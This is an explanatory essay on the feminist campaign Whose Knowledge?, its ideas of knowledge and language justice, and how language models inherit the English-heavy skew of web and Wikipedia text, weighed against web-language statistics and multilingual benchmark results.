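# Whose Knowledge? on AI training data, large language models and language technologies

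## What is Whose Knowledge?, and what does it mean by knowledge justice and language justice?

Whose Knowledge? is a feminist campaign that works to bring the knowledge of marginalised communities onto the internet. Anasuya Sengupta, Adele Vrana and Siko Bouterse, who had all been involved with Wikipedia, founded it in about 2016. Its members organise Wikipedia editing, study which languages people can use online, and support community archives. They have also become critics of artificial intelligence, arguing that systems trained on web text take on the web's bias towards English and towards knowledge from Europe and North America.

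A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A model's training data is the text, speech or images it learns from. Engineers call a language low-resource when little digital text or speech exists for such training, regardless of how many people speak it. Amharic, for example, has tens of millions of speakers in Ethiopia but usually counts as low-resource.

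### The campaign and its people

The founders are insiders who criticise Wikipedia. Sengupta was chief grantmaking officer of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind the encyclopaedia (Robert Bosch Academy, 2023). Vrana was the foundation's director of strategic partnerships (First Voices Indigenous Radio, *Adele Vrana, Anasuya Sengupta and Tash Terry*), and Bouterse is a Wikipedia editor. In *Decolonizing Knowledge, Decolonizing the Internet*, a keynote to American digital librarians, Sengupta (2018) described her attitude to Wikipedia as "tough love".

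The date of 2016 is an inference from an early project she described in the same keynote. Two years earlier, Bouterse had asked Michael Connolly Mishkwish, a scholar from the Kumeyaay people of southern California and northern Mexico, which Wikipedia article he would like to work on. The campaigners expected him to choose the page on the Kumeyaay or something on Kumeyaay astronomy, but he chose the California Gold Rush. For him, and for Indigenous communities across California, the Gold Rush was a state-sponsored genocide, yet the article told the story almost entirely from the settlers' side and carried a picture called "The Attack", which showed Native people attacking whites. He and the Wikipedians replaced the picture that day. The story illustrates the campaign's aims, because Mishkwish wanted a say in an article that everybody reads, which is a larger demand than a better article about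 his own people.

It is less clear who leads the campaign in 2026, but the most recent head named in public records is Sengupta. PMAC's *Anasuya Sengupta*, a conference biography from 2025, still calls her co-director. US tax filings, as compiled in Civic Intelligence's *Anasuya Sengupta*, list her as co-president for 2021 and 2022 and as executive director for 2024. Whose Knowledge?'s *Holding Complexity Building Continuity*, the organisation's own account of 2025, describes a year of "democratizing leadership", with a larger operational leadership team, a new programming committee and new board members, but names no director.

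Its best-known effort on Wikipedia is #VisibleWikiWomen, a recurring drive to add pictures of notable women. Sengupta reported that the organisers hoped for 100 images in the first month, March 2018, and got more than 800. The language programme published the *State of the Internet's Languages* report in 2022 with the Oxford Internet Institute and India's Centre for Internet and Society. Whose Knowledge? has since studied how people with visual impairments in South Asia navigate the internet in Hindi, Urdu and Bengali, and found that weak technical support for those languages pushes them to use English. With DAIR, an independent AI research institute, it is also mapping language technology that African communities build for themselves. The archives programme brings together people who keep community records, 40 of whom met in Brighton in April 2025.

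### The minoritised majority and its knowledge

The campaign speaks for what it calls the world's "minoritised majority". The mission statement on Charity Navigator's *Whose Knowledge Question Mark* describes them as people made into minorities by "historical and ongoing structures of power and privilege". Sengupta usually names women, Indigenous peoples, LGBTQI people, people of colour, and everyone from the Global South (Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific). The Global North usually means the richer, historically colonising countries. Together, the groups she names are most of humanity, so "minority" here refers to how much power they have rather than how many they are.

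The term is useful, but it groups together people who hold power over one another. Sengupta acknowledges that this applies to her. She comes from an "upper-caste" Indian family and calls herself an anti-caste savarna woman (savarna castes are those above the Dalits, whom the caste order treated as "untouchable"). She told the librarians about the discomfort of being "both oppressed and oppressor".

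Knowledge justice is the campaign's name for its aim, which is for marginalised communities to be recognised as makers and keepers of knowledge and to have power over how others record and share it. Recognition comes first because what some people know is called "culture" rather than knowledge. Sengupta quoted the semiotician Walter Mignolo's question about why this happens in *Whose Heritage?*, a talk at the British museum Tate in about 2024, and explained that the campaign hardly uses the word "culture" for this reason. On power, she has drawn on the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith, who describes Indigenous research as a struggle for autonomy. In practice, this means that communities design and lead the research about themselves.

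Sengupta calls the work of getting there "decolonizing the internet". In 2018 she defined it as talking openly about whose stories people tell, whose faces they see, and whose bodies and ideas they protect. She saw it as a remedy for a "hidden crisis of unknowing", in which people do violence to each other partly because they know so little of each other, and she denied that it was a zero-sum game. This is a gentle definition, closer to education than to revolt. Her Tate talk was more confrontational. She rejected the idea that technology companies are disruptors and traced a direct line from colonialism through capitalism to "tech capital", giving the example that Amazon and Microsoft together control more than half of cloud storage. In this second sense, decolonizing means changing who owns and designs the technology, and more varied articles on the same two companies' servers would not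 be enough. The campaign's writing uses both senses, so readers have to check each time which one it means.

### Two ways of wronging a knower

The philosophy behind this comes from Miranda Fricker, a feminist philosopher who coined the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower". Sengupta (2020) named Fricker's two forms of it, testimonial and hermeneutical, in *and questions of epistemic (in)justice*, a set of slides on the internet's languages. She had explained both in the 2018 keynote.

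Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Sengupta's example is police officers dealing with Black men on the streets of the United States. A man may describe exactly what happened, in words the officer understands, and the officer may still discount his account because of who he is.

Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone has spoken. In Fricker's account, a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to make sense of their own experience, or to make others understand it. Sengupta's example is a woman who suffers sexual harassment in a culture without the concept of sexual harassment. She knows that something is wrong but has no accepted name for it to use in a complaint. Sengupta explains the idea a little differently from Fricker, describing people who fail to understand someone else's experience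 because they "disbelieve a concept". This is closer to testimonial injustice, since in Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice the concept is missing for everyone and nobody needs to disbelieve it.

The difference matters for an encyclopaedia or a database. Editors who reject a Kumeyaay account of the Gold Rush because of where it comes from commit a testimonial injustice, which fairer editors could correct. But if the database has no category for a Kumeyaay idea, even fair-minded editors will lose it. Sengupta raises this second problem in the Tate talk when she asks whose ways of classifying the world underlie Wikidata, the store of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia and supplies many other services.

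### From Polanyi to the museum

In the most distinctive argument of her Tate talk, Sengupta explains why some knowledge never reaches the editors. She draws on Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British scientist who wrote about tacit knowledge, which people have in their skills and habits but haven't put into words. She takes from him the point that all knowledge is embodied, meaning that somebody has it. What people call formal knowledge is the part that has left an artefact, such as a book, a journal article or a recording. She used her own talk as an example. Someone was recording it, and someone would write the metadata (the catalogue entry by which others find it). Without the recording and metadata, she said, it would be one human talking somewhere in the world, and nobody would count it as knowledge.

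She next argues that an artefact needs an institution behind it. Tate's catalogue entries carry an authority that those of a small community archive do not. So what passes for the world's knowledge depends first on who has the means to leave artefacts, and then on whose artefacts a respected institution vouches for, neither of which measures the quality of the knowledge.

This last step is Sengupta's, not Polanyi's. Polanyi was arguing against the positivist picture of science as a body of fully explicit statements, and his best-known line is that "we can know more than we can tell". If he was right, a recording made to preserve oral knowledge will leave some of it out. Sengupta partly acknowledges this. In 2018 she described embodied and "disembodied" knowledge as a continuum: when Stan Rodriguez, a Kumeyaay speaker, tells his people's stories of the cosmos, the knowledge is embodied, and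 a video of him is a disembodied artefact, which may in turn change what people later know and tell.

The consequences are severe for oral and signed languages. Sengupta counts between 7,000 and 8,000 spoken and signed languages in the world, half of them oral. Their speakers may have knowledge of medicine, law, history and astronomy but leave almost nothing that a library would catalogue. Unwritten knowledge can still last. Sengupta opened the talk by singing a *vachana*, a short devotional poem, by Akka Mahadevi, who opposed patriarchy and caste in twelfth-century India. People had passed it on by voice for more than eight hundred years before digital archives took it up. Signed knowledge needs a different kind of record, because a written transcript is a translation into another language. To give deaf readers the summary of its languages report, the campaign published 19 short videos in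 International Sign, presented by deaf signers, as its 2023 activity report in Impala's *Whose Knowledge Question Mark* describes.

Writing does not fully solve the problem either. In her slides, Sengupta quotes a complaint that writers of Sinhala, a Sri Lankan language with a long literature, cannot type its combined letters, and that one letter is dying out because no keyboard recognises it. The Unicode standard does support combined Sinhala letters, through an invisible joining character, so keyboards and fonts are probably more to blame. This directly affects AI, because a language model can learn only from artefacts, and mostly from typed ones.

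### Language as a proxy for knowledge

Whose Knowledge? counts languages because they can be counted, at least roughly, while the amount of the world's knowledge that is online cannot. *Language Justice* calls language "a good proxy for, or way to understand, knowledge", because different languages can represent different ways of knowing. It applies this idea to print, citing Google's estimate that the world's 130 million books are in about 480 languages. That is at most 7 per cent of some 7,000 languages, and even fewer have reached the internet. The campaign reasons that if a language is missing, most of what its speakers know is probably missing too.

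Language justice follows from this. Its aim is for people to be able to read, create and govern digital content and tools in their own languages, spoken or signed. Governing is the most demanding part of that aim. A person who can read a translated website benefits from it but has no part in deciding what it contains.

The idea that language is a proxy for knowledge combines two claims. The first is that where there is little text in a language, outsiders will find little of what its speakers know. The second is that a language shapes what its speakers think. Whose Knowledge? quotes a Potawatomi elder who calls her people's language "our way of seeing the world", too beautiful for English to explain, and Sengupta cites Frantz Fanon to similar effect. Linguists have argued for decades over how far language shapes thought, and the stronger versions of the idea have few defenders. The first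 claim is enough for the campaign's argument about training data, and it would hold even if everything said in Potawatomi could also be said in English, as long as nobody had done so.

Even the modest claim has exceptions, some of them in Sengupta's own life. She speaks six languages but reads and writes only two, English and Hindi. The books she credits with teaching her to "decolonize" herself include those of Edward Said, Audre Lorde and bell hooks, who all wrote in English. Thenmozhi Soundararajan, a Dalit organiser whose words she played to the librarians, was also speaking English, and the Gold Rush article that Mishkwish corrected is on the English Wikipedia. A count by language would add all of these to the English total. Sengupta repeats her mother's description of English as the imperial language that is also "the connecting language". An Indian feminist and a Kumeyaay historian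 can use it to talk to each other.

The opposite error is more awkward for the campaign. A large body of text in an Asian or African language might contain only what that society's powerful people chose to write down. Soundararajan's account of caste is the clearest example. She said upper castes kept knowledge to themselves from the beginning, and threatened to cut the tongues of Dalits who so much as listened to it and pour lead into their ears. This exclusion did not depend on Europeans. She added that Dalit women make up 0.1 per cent of India's journalists, intellectuals and media owners. If that figure is roughly right, a huge new collection of Indian newspapers would make a model much better at Indian languages but teach it very little that Dalit women had chosen to say. Yet people also expressed dissent in these languages. Akka Mahadevi's *vachanas*, which belong to a movement against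 caste, are in Kannada, today the official language of an Indian state.

Whose Knowledge? could reasonably reply that its writings already acknowledge that the languages which dominate the internet are either colonial or "regionally dominant", so its target was never English alone. It also doesn't rely on language alone to find out who is missing. It has supported Dalit History Month, which brings Dalit history onto Wikipedia, and a queer archive in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and a missing language is not the main problem in either case. Language works best as a proxy for missing knowledge when a language has no digital text at all, which is strong evidence that knowledge is absent, and it works much less well for Hindi or Spanish.

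Sengupta treats representation as necessary but insufficient for inclusion. When a questioner in 2018 complained that northern institutions had turned diversity into a brand, Sengupta agreed that it easily becomes a checklist, with one Latina and one African American in the room, and said that there is "no real inclusion" unless those people also design the agenda and take part as equal partners. Similarly, a developer could gather text in every written language and still leave the speakers no say in what the developer collects or builds. This view answers the objection about caste because it shifts attention from the language to the people who control it. It also makes the campaign's case harder to prove with numbers, because a count of languages can reveal missing knowledge but not whether justice has been done.

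## How, in its view, do language models inherit the inequalities of the web?

The campaign discusses language models most fully in a short article that Pozo, Alonso and Berríos (2023) wrote for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of internet rights groups. It came out on 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Claudia Pozo coordinates the Language Justice programme at Whose Knowledge?. Ana Alonso Ortíz is a linguist who speaks Zapotec, an Indigenous language of southern Mexico, and Aldo Berríos teaches Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people of Chile and Argentina. Sengupta did not co-write the article, and her own remarks on AI focus more on ownership and labour than on text.

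### From colonisation to the dataset

Pozo and colleagues argue that colonisation, genocide and resource extraction turned languages that once dominated their regions into "minority" languages, and that over 40 per cent of the world's languages are now in danger of dying out. By their count, about 4,000 of more than 7,000 languages have a script, and most of those scripts came about through colonisation rather than from the speakers. Even languages with a script were usually marginal in universities and publishing, unless they were English or another European colonial language. When people began to fill the web with text, most languages had hardly any history of print, while a few had centuries of it.

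The history is too sweeping in places. Many of today's small languages, including most of the several hundred in Papua New Guinea, never had millions of speakers. Colonial scripts also had a mixed effect, since the missionaries who devised alphabets left Bible translations that are still among the longest texts in some languages. Neither point weakens the argument much, because a language with three thousand speakers and no printing press would have had just as little text to put on the web, whatever the reason it was small.

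Platforms add to the inequality for reasons that are partly technical and mostly economic. Major services offer fewer menus and less user support in minority languages, and according to the APC article over 90 per cent of Africans have to switch to a second language to use some of them. The authors add that the internet is dangerous for people who face several kinds of discrimination at once, which gives them another reason not to publish. The material online is therefore roughly a record of how "a privileged minority" understands the world. The authors do not blame technology companies for all of this, but they think the industry's values keep it going.

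Developers then train models on that content and pay people to improve the datasets. The article describes this work as slow and emotionally demanding, and says most of it is done in countries where labour is cheap and regulation is loose. Yet the improvements go to dominant languages, usually English. Indigenous languages are "doubly or triply excluded", because most have no written form and none offers developers a large market.

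Bangla is a good test of which steps matter most. BehanBox, an Indian news site, reports that Bangla has 242 million speakers but counts as low-resource, in an article where the Bangladeshi researcher Nova Ahmed compares language models to old imperial hierarchies. Dutch has about a tenth as many speakers and does not usually count as low-resource. Bangla had its own script and a large printed literature well before the web, so its disadvantage arose later, with the platforms and the money.

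AI investment doesn't follow colonial lines exactly either. Undark (2025), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that investment and model-building are concentrated in the United States, China and parts of Western Europe. Pozo and colleagues themselves count Mandarin and Arabic among the well-served languages, and Mandarin owes its place there to the size of China's market and the power of its state. So the economic step matters independently of colonial history, although that history helps to explain which countries have rich markets today.

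Ajao, in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI, a Reflection of Society on Low-Resourced Languages*, argues that a few dominant languages shape how developers evaluate models as well as how they train them. A company that tests its model only in English will not find out that the model fails in Yoruba, so nobody will pay to fix it.

### Why the frequent account wins

The article describes a single step between web content and the finished model, in which datasets "feed" the views of the privileged minority to the model. It doesn't explain why training leads a model to repeat the most common account of something when the rarer accounts are in its training data too.

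MultiLingual, a magazine for the translation industry, gives the standard example of a model that might continue "The cat sat on the…" with "mat", "floor" or "sofa". During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model so that the word that really came next would have been slightly more probable. The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. Suppose a share *f* of the texts continue a sentence in one way and the rest in another, and the model gives the first continuation probability *q*. The average penalty is then −*f* log *q* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* equals *f*, that is, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data.

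Suppose a dam floods a valley, drives out 9,000 villagers and employs 1,000 engineers and officials. The web has 1,000 pages about it. Officials, engineers and newspapers wrote 900 of them, which describe a triumph of engineering, and villagers wrote the other 100, which describe the loss of their land. A model that has learned these pages well will give the first account a probability of about 90 per cent and the second about 10 per cent. Nine out of ten people who lived through the event were villagers, but neither that proportion nor the accuracy of each account affects the calculation.

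Up to this point the model only reproduces the web's skew, but the skew can grow when a chatbot has to produce one answer. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, every user hears about the triumph. A milder setting, a temperature of 0.5, squares each probability and rescales the results, which shrinks the villagers' 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Developers also change the frequencies before training starts by discarding spam, duplicates and pages they judge badly written. Suppose their filter keeps 80 per cent of the official pages but only 30 per cent of the villagers', which contain more spelling mistakes and switch between two languages. The villagers' share then falls to 4 per cent, with 30 pages against 720. If developers instead skip the filter and include each village page five times, the villagers' share rises to 36 per cent. Such repetition is common. When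 OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it went through the Wikipedia text more than three times but got through less than half of its main collection of web pages.

The frequencies in the data are a model's starting point, and later training can change how it answers. People rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it towards the ones the raters prefer. If the raters like answers that give both accounts of the dam, the model can learn to give both every time, even though its data is still split 90 to 10. If they know only the official account and mark the other as an error, the model may leave out the villagers' account altogether. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. When a user asks what the villagers thought, the 100 pages become the relevant ones, and those pages usually describe the loss of the land.

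But five times zero pages is still zero. A similar problem affects whole languages. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) notes that a model which has seen enough of a low-resource language can often translate out of it reasonably well, and looks for ways to improve translation into it. It proposes turning what linguists know about the language's grammar into a series of changes that bring an English sentence closer to the target structure. For material, the researchers chose 50 sentences from a textbook of Ainu, an Indigenous language of northern Japan. This approach could make up for some missing text, provided that somebody has already described the grammar.

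Synthetic text, which one model writes to train another, has a similar limit. *TopXGen* (2025) reports that it helps smaller models translate into low-resource languages, but only if the language is one that the model writing the text already "understands pretty well". Later training can therefore do a lot for a language that already has some presence in the data, but very little for other languages.

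### The Wikipedia loop

The campaign's sharpest claim about language models concerns Wikipedia, which is central to the campaign's work and a popular source of training data. In May 2023 Mariana Fossatti, a Uruguayan sociologist and the campaign's Decolonizing Wikipedia coordinator according to GenderIT's profile *Mariana Fossatti*, told Vice's technology section, Motherboard, that Wikipedia and language models are in a feedback loop that introduces more bias. She explained that Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, but the English one is much richer than the others, and "we are feeding AI systems with this body of knowledge", as Whose Knowledge?'s *AI Is Tearing Wikipedia Apart* (2023) quotes her.

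Those words describe how Wikipedia's imbalances pass into the models. Claire Woodcock, who wrote the Motherboard article, described how the models could in turn affect Wikipedia. Some editors wanted to use chatbots to write Wikipedia articles. If they did, and developers then trained new models on those articles, the new models would inherit the old models' errors and slants. Others in the community worried that machine-written text would overwhelm Wikipedia's lesser-known editions.

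Sengupta's figures on who edits Wikipedia suggest what the models are taking in. In her Tate talk, she said that one in ten editors are women and that the Global South contributes about 20 per cent of the content. Whose Knowledge? (2021) appears to give the same estimate in reverse, saying that 20 per cent of the world edits 80 per cent of Wikipedia. It added that there are more articles about Antarctica than about most African countries. "20 per cent of the world" can only refer to the regions where most editors live, because Sengupta puts the number of people who edit at 80,000, or about one person in 100,000.

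A language model learns from what Wikipedia's editors write, and who they are is an imperfect guide to that. *Wikipedia has a huge gender equality problem*, a researcher's article in The Reporter for Kids, is more useful here because it covers both the editors and the content. It puts women at 10 to 15 per cent of editors, close to Sengupta's figure, and reports that only 19 per cent of biographies are about women. IUP's *Vetter Publishes Article on Wikipedia's Role in Training Large Languages Models* (2025) reports that Matt Vetter, Jialei Jiang and Zachary McDowell interviewed experts about the relationship between Wikipedia and language models, and recorded concerns that AI systems would perpetuate Wikipedia's biases. Such interviews show that informed people are worried, but they don't measure how much of the bias reaches the models.

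Small languages provide better evidence for the return half of the loop. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, points out that Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in a language with few speakers. People fill these editions with poor machine translations, models train on the pages, and the next translations are no better. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Fossatti was worried about the richness of English, whereas the harm here is that models learn a damaged version of the small language itself.

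English Wikipedia has since tried to break the loop on its own site by banning AI-generated articles, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). But English Wikipedia needed this protection least, and an edition with a handful of volunteers would struggle to enforce such a ban even if it adopted one.

Chatbots may also affect who becomes a Wikipedia editor. Search engines used to send readers to Wikipedia, and a few of them stayed to write or donate. According to the Greek summary in ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), a July 2026 study by Open Future and Wikimedia CH argues that this cycle is breaking. If fewer readers arrive, the campaign will find it harder to raise women's share of editors above one in ten, because fewer women who might have become editors will visit the site.

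### Telegraphs, plantations and the training set

Sengupta's wider argument is about who owns the system. In April 2026 she was a guest on If You Were In Charge, a podcast from the International Civil Society Action Network. According to the show notes, she traced a direct line from the British Empire's telegraph networks to today's technology monopolies. The notes attribute the phrase "plantation tech" to her but don't define it. In the podcast's own words, they describe the internet as "a monocrop", a plantation of knowledge in English owned by a few corporations. They also list a segment titled "We are the training set", on AI and data extraction.

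The link between undersea cables and empire is well documented. Science Museum Group's *The legacy of undersea cables* explains that cable companies chose islands under colonial rule, such as Fiji, because occupation protected the cables from interference, and that Britain gained better communication across its empire in return. An essay in Branch, an online magazine about technology and climate, quotes a harsher account, in which governors used the telegraph to coordinate as soon as resistance broke out.

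In a 2019 article summarised by the online notebook thememexofegg, D. Thorat linked the digital divide in the Global South to where nineteenth-century companies laid their telegraph cables, and argued that those routes still put India at a disadvantage. Mozilla Foundation's *Proposed Undersea Cables in Africa Exemplify Digital Colonialism* presents a similar criticism from research on technology companies' new cables, which African stakeholders have had little part in planning.

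This helps explain who controls the infrastructure, but much less about what a model learns, because a cable carries Bangla as easily as English. English itself is a more plausible link between empire and training data. It spread with British rule and later became the main language of science and software, though by then American power had at least as much to do with it.

The plantation comparison also works only in part. It fits the concentration of ownership and the dominance of one crop, but a plantation takes land away from the people who lived on it. A writer whose text a company copies still has the original, but loses control over the text and perhaps income, if the model competes with them.

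"We are the training set" is also in tension with the APC article. Pozo and colleagues complain that models leave most languages out, while the complaint in the podcast notes is that companies take people's data. Both can be true, since a Hindi speaker who posts in English contributes data without adding any in Hindi. But collecting more data, the obvious remedy for exclusion, makes extraction worse unless the speakers have a say in it.

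### Hidden labour, and whether AI is intelligent

People who are missing from the data may still be employed to work on it. In *The internet reinforces injustice and prejudice*, an interview with Krainer (2024), Sengupta said that human workers clean, repair and maintain the data behind AI, and that companies exploit such workers in Nairobi and Bangalore while users in Berlin or London put questions to ChatGPT. She gave no figures, but Time magazine had reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. Together with the APC article's point about dominant languages, this suggests that a Kenyan worker whose first language is Kikuyu may spend the day improving a model's English.

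In the same interview, Sengupta called AI "neither artificial nor intelligent", a phrase that the scholar Kate Crawford had used in her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. The first half is a reminder of the human labour behind AI, though an odd one, since "artificial" means made by people. The second half has aged badly. Sengupta argued that these systems only seem intelligent because they imitate human conversation. In July 2024, less than six months after the interview, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system built around a language model, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of the human contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so sounding human could not help it. The people who set the problems already had solutions, but AlphaProof had to find its proofs itself.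 Models have become much more capable since then. One can still ask whether they understand or experience anything, but they plainly do more than imitate conversation.

Her arguments about labour and data don't depend on the remark. Low pay for distressing work is just as wrong when the product is brilliant. Greater intelligence makes some difference to the argument about data. A capable model may detect that 900 pages about a dam all repeat the same press release, and search for other accounts. It can also work out a proof from what it has already learned. But it cannot work out what the villagers lost when the valley flooded unless somebody recorded it.

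## Does the evidence support the argument?

The campaign's main evidence is the *State of the Internet's Languages* report (the STIL report), which Whose Knowledge? and its partners launched on 23 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. It measures the web and doesn't test any language models. So it can support the claim that the text available for training is lopsided, but only experiments on models can show whether the models reproduce the imbalance.

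### What the STIL report measured

*Does the internet speak your language?* (Whose Knowledge?, 2022) examined which languages people could use on 11 websites, 12 Android apps and 16 iOS apps. Wikipedia, Google Search and Facebook each supported more than 100. Across all 39 products, though, support was concentrated in European colonial languages and a few regionally dominant ones, such as Arabic and Mandarin.

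Martin Dittus and Mark Graham then compared about 300 editions of Wikipedia and found that the average edition had only a small fraction of the English edition's content. The number of speakers didn't explain the differences, since the Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Arabic and Mandarin editions were all much smaller than the English one. (Mandarin is a special case, because China blocks Wikipedia and Chinese readers have large encyclopaedias of their own.) On Google Maps, they found that Bengali and Hindi labels were largely limited to South Asia, and that Zulu, Xhosa and Guaraní were almost absent, although each has millions of speakers.

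The rest of the report consists of personal accounts. Paska Darmawan, from Indonesia, described looking for LGBTQIA+ material in Indonesian, finding page after page of hostile text, and turning to English. The contributors aren't a random sample, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are. But Darmawan's account does show a problem that a count of languages would miss. There is plenty of Indonesian text online, and a model trained on more of it could learn more of the hostility.

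### Seven per cent of what?

The campaign's figure of 7 per cent is the share of languages with published books, calculated by dividing Google's count of about 480 by 7,000. It does not measure the share of languages online or the share of people who can read in their own language.

The figure of 480 is also probably too low. Bible translators alone have published at least a New Testament in well over a thousand languages, so 480 may be the number that Google had catalogued. It doesn't fit well with the campaign's other numbers either. Whose Knowledge? says that even fewer languages are available online than in print, but on the same page it gives the STIL report's estimate that roughly 500 are represented online.

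The larger problem is that a percentage of languages does not show how many people are affected. Pimienta (2026), in *Linguistic diversity on the Internet*, calculates that only 336 languages have more than a million speakers, but over 95 per cent of people speak one of them. Most languages of that size have some digital existence. He concludes that about 95 per cent of languages are shut out of the internet, while nearly 95 per cent of people could in theory use it in their own language.

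Both halves of that conclusion matter to the campaign. If the concern is lost knowledge, a language with 3,000 speakers counts as much as any other, because what its speakers know about their land may be recorded nowhere else. If the concern is how many people technology fails, "in theory" is a large qualification, as Pimienta's own figures show. He estimates that about 750 languages have the encoding that computers need, fewer than 400 have real content on the web, and about 100 have content that search tools readily find. Fewer than half of those 100 have enough text for a large language model.

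### How much of the web is in English?

Articles about the web's bias often say that about 60 per cent of online content is in English. That figure comes from W3Techs, a company that tracks web technologies, which put English at 63.7 per cent and Chinese at 1.3 per cent in 2022. Pimienta (2022), in *Resource*, distrusts it because W3Techs runs language-recognition software on the home pages of the ten million most visited sites, so a site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten thousand. He adds that the software records only one language per home page, and a site that offers dozens of languages will often count as English. The Internet Health Report once said that more than half of the web was in English, but later called such numbers "likely to be flawed".

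Pimienta estimates that English accounts for 19.6 per cent and Chinese for 21.6 per cent, with a margin of a fifth either way. He too works without counting pages, by taking each language's share of the people online and adjusting it for traffic, subscriptions, software support and similar factors. English speakers, for example, are 14.8 per cent of connected people, and the adjustment multiplies this by 1.32. The method assumes that the amount of content in a language is roughly proportional to its number of users online. It would be poor at detecting a language whose speakers are online in large numbers but write little in it, which the campaign believes is true of many languages.

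For AI, the mix of languages in the data developers collect matters more than the mix on the whole web. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) found that in July 2025 English made up 45 per cent of the addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Chinese made up 5 per cent, far below Pimienta's estimate for the web. English accounted for 56 per cent of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, but only 21 per cent of YouTube videos. About 19 per cent of people speak English.

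The imbalance can grow again when a developer chooses what to train on. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham cite a figure of 93 per cent English for the training data of early GPT models. So the campaign's argument doesn't depend on the doubtful 60 per cent, because even if Pimienta is right about the web, English has been heavily over-represented in models' training data.

### The same questions in 131 languages

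If models simply inherited this imbalance, the best of them should do badly in most African and Asian languages. *Global PIQA* (2025) is the broadest test of that prediction, with more than 350 contributors from over 65 countries. Google's Gemini models translated 103 everyday questions, about how objects behave or how long things take, into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Contributors also wrote 100 questions per language from scratch, many about local food, customs or stories. These have two possible answers each, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

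The researchers tested 146 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the best score that any model reached.

| Language | Same questions, translated | Questions written locally |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 96% |
| Bengali | 99% | 98% |
| Hausa | 99% | 98% |
| Amharic | 98% | 93% |
| Yoruba | 93% | 90% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
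| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Ekpeye | 32% | 70% |

This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the campaign's claim. Engineers call Amharic low-resource, yet the best model correctly answers almost every question translated into it. The best score fell below 90 per cent in only six of the 131 varieties. These scores also make one of Pimienta's figures look out of date, since he wrote in January 2026 that fewer than twenty languages had fully functional major language models.

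The failures are severe, however, and in Ekpeye the best model did little better than guessing. Ekpeye, Idoma and Urhobo are all Nigerian languages, and the sample also favours languages whose speakers include researchers in the field. It contains no Indigenous language of the Americas, so it can't test the claim for Zapotec or Mapudungun, the languages of two of the three people who wrote the campaign's article on language models.

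Results are worse for open models, which anyone can download and run. The best one tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1 per cent on the translated questions in European languages but 60.5 per cent in sub-Saharan African languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found a similar divide among six families of open models. On questions with two possible answers, Gemma 4 scored close to 99 per cent in the best-resourced languages, while every family scored between 60 and 69 per cent in the least-resourced ones. The gap between languages is therefore much wider for a community that needs a free model it can run itself than for a subscriber to the best commercial model.

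English also doesn't always come first. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models on language comprehension in 12 languages. The models consistently did better in several Romance languages than in English, even though some of those languages have less training text. They fell short of human readers in all 12. The amount of text clearly matters a great deal for languages that have very little, but above some level other things seem to matter more, perhaps including how closely a language resembles others in the data.

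### Fluent answers and correct ones

Multiple-choice scores don't measure how well a model writes, and fluency in a language is a poor guide to accuracy in it. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) put 50 questions to eight models in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. The Kazakh and Mongolian answers read smoothly but scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower than the English ones. The set of questions is small, but the pattern is worrying because users are less likely to doubt a fluent answer than a clumsy one.

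A model can write a language fluently and still miss basic errors in it. *M-GATE* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a convincing Finnish paragraph but accepts a word whose ending breaks vowel harmony, the rule about which vowels can go together, a mistake Finnish children would notice. Many models that translated competently were near chance at spotting grammatical errors. In the lowest-resource languages, even translation often fails. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through other languages and back, then scored how much of the original was preserved. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 in high-resource languages but 75.4 in African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored only 43.7.

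A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked whether each was true. On average, the models ranked a random true claim above a random false one about five more times in every hundred in English than in the other languages (a gap of 0.046). The gap was more than twice as large for the two smallest models. When models judged a claim correctly in English, they misjudged the same claim in another language 15.7 per cent of the time. A correction method closed three-quarters of the average gap, which suggests that the models already had much of the knowledge but failed to use it.

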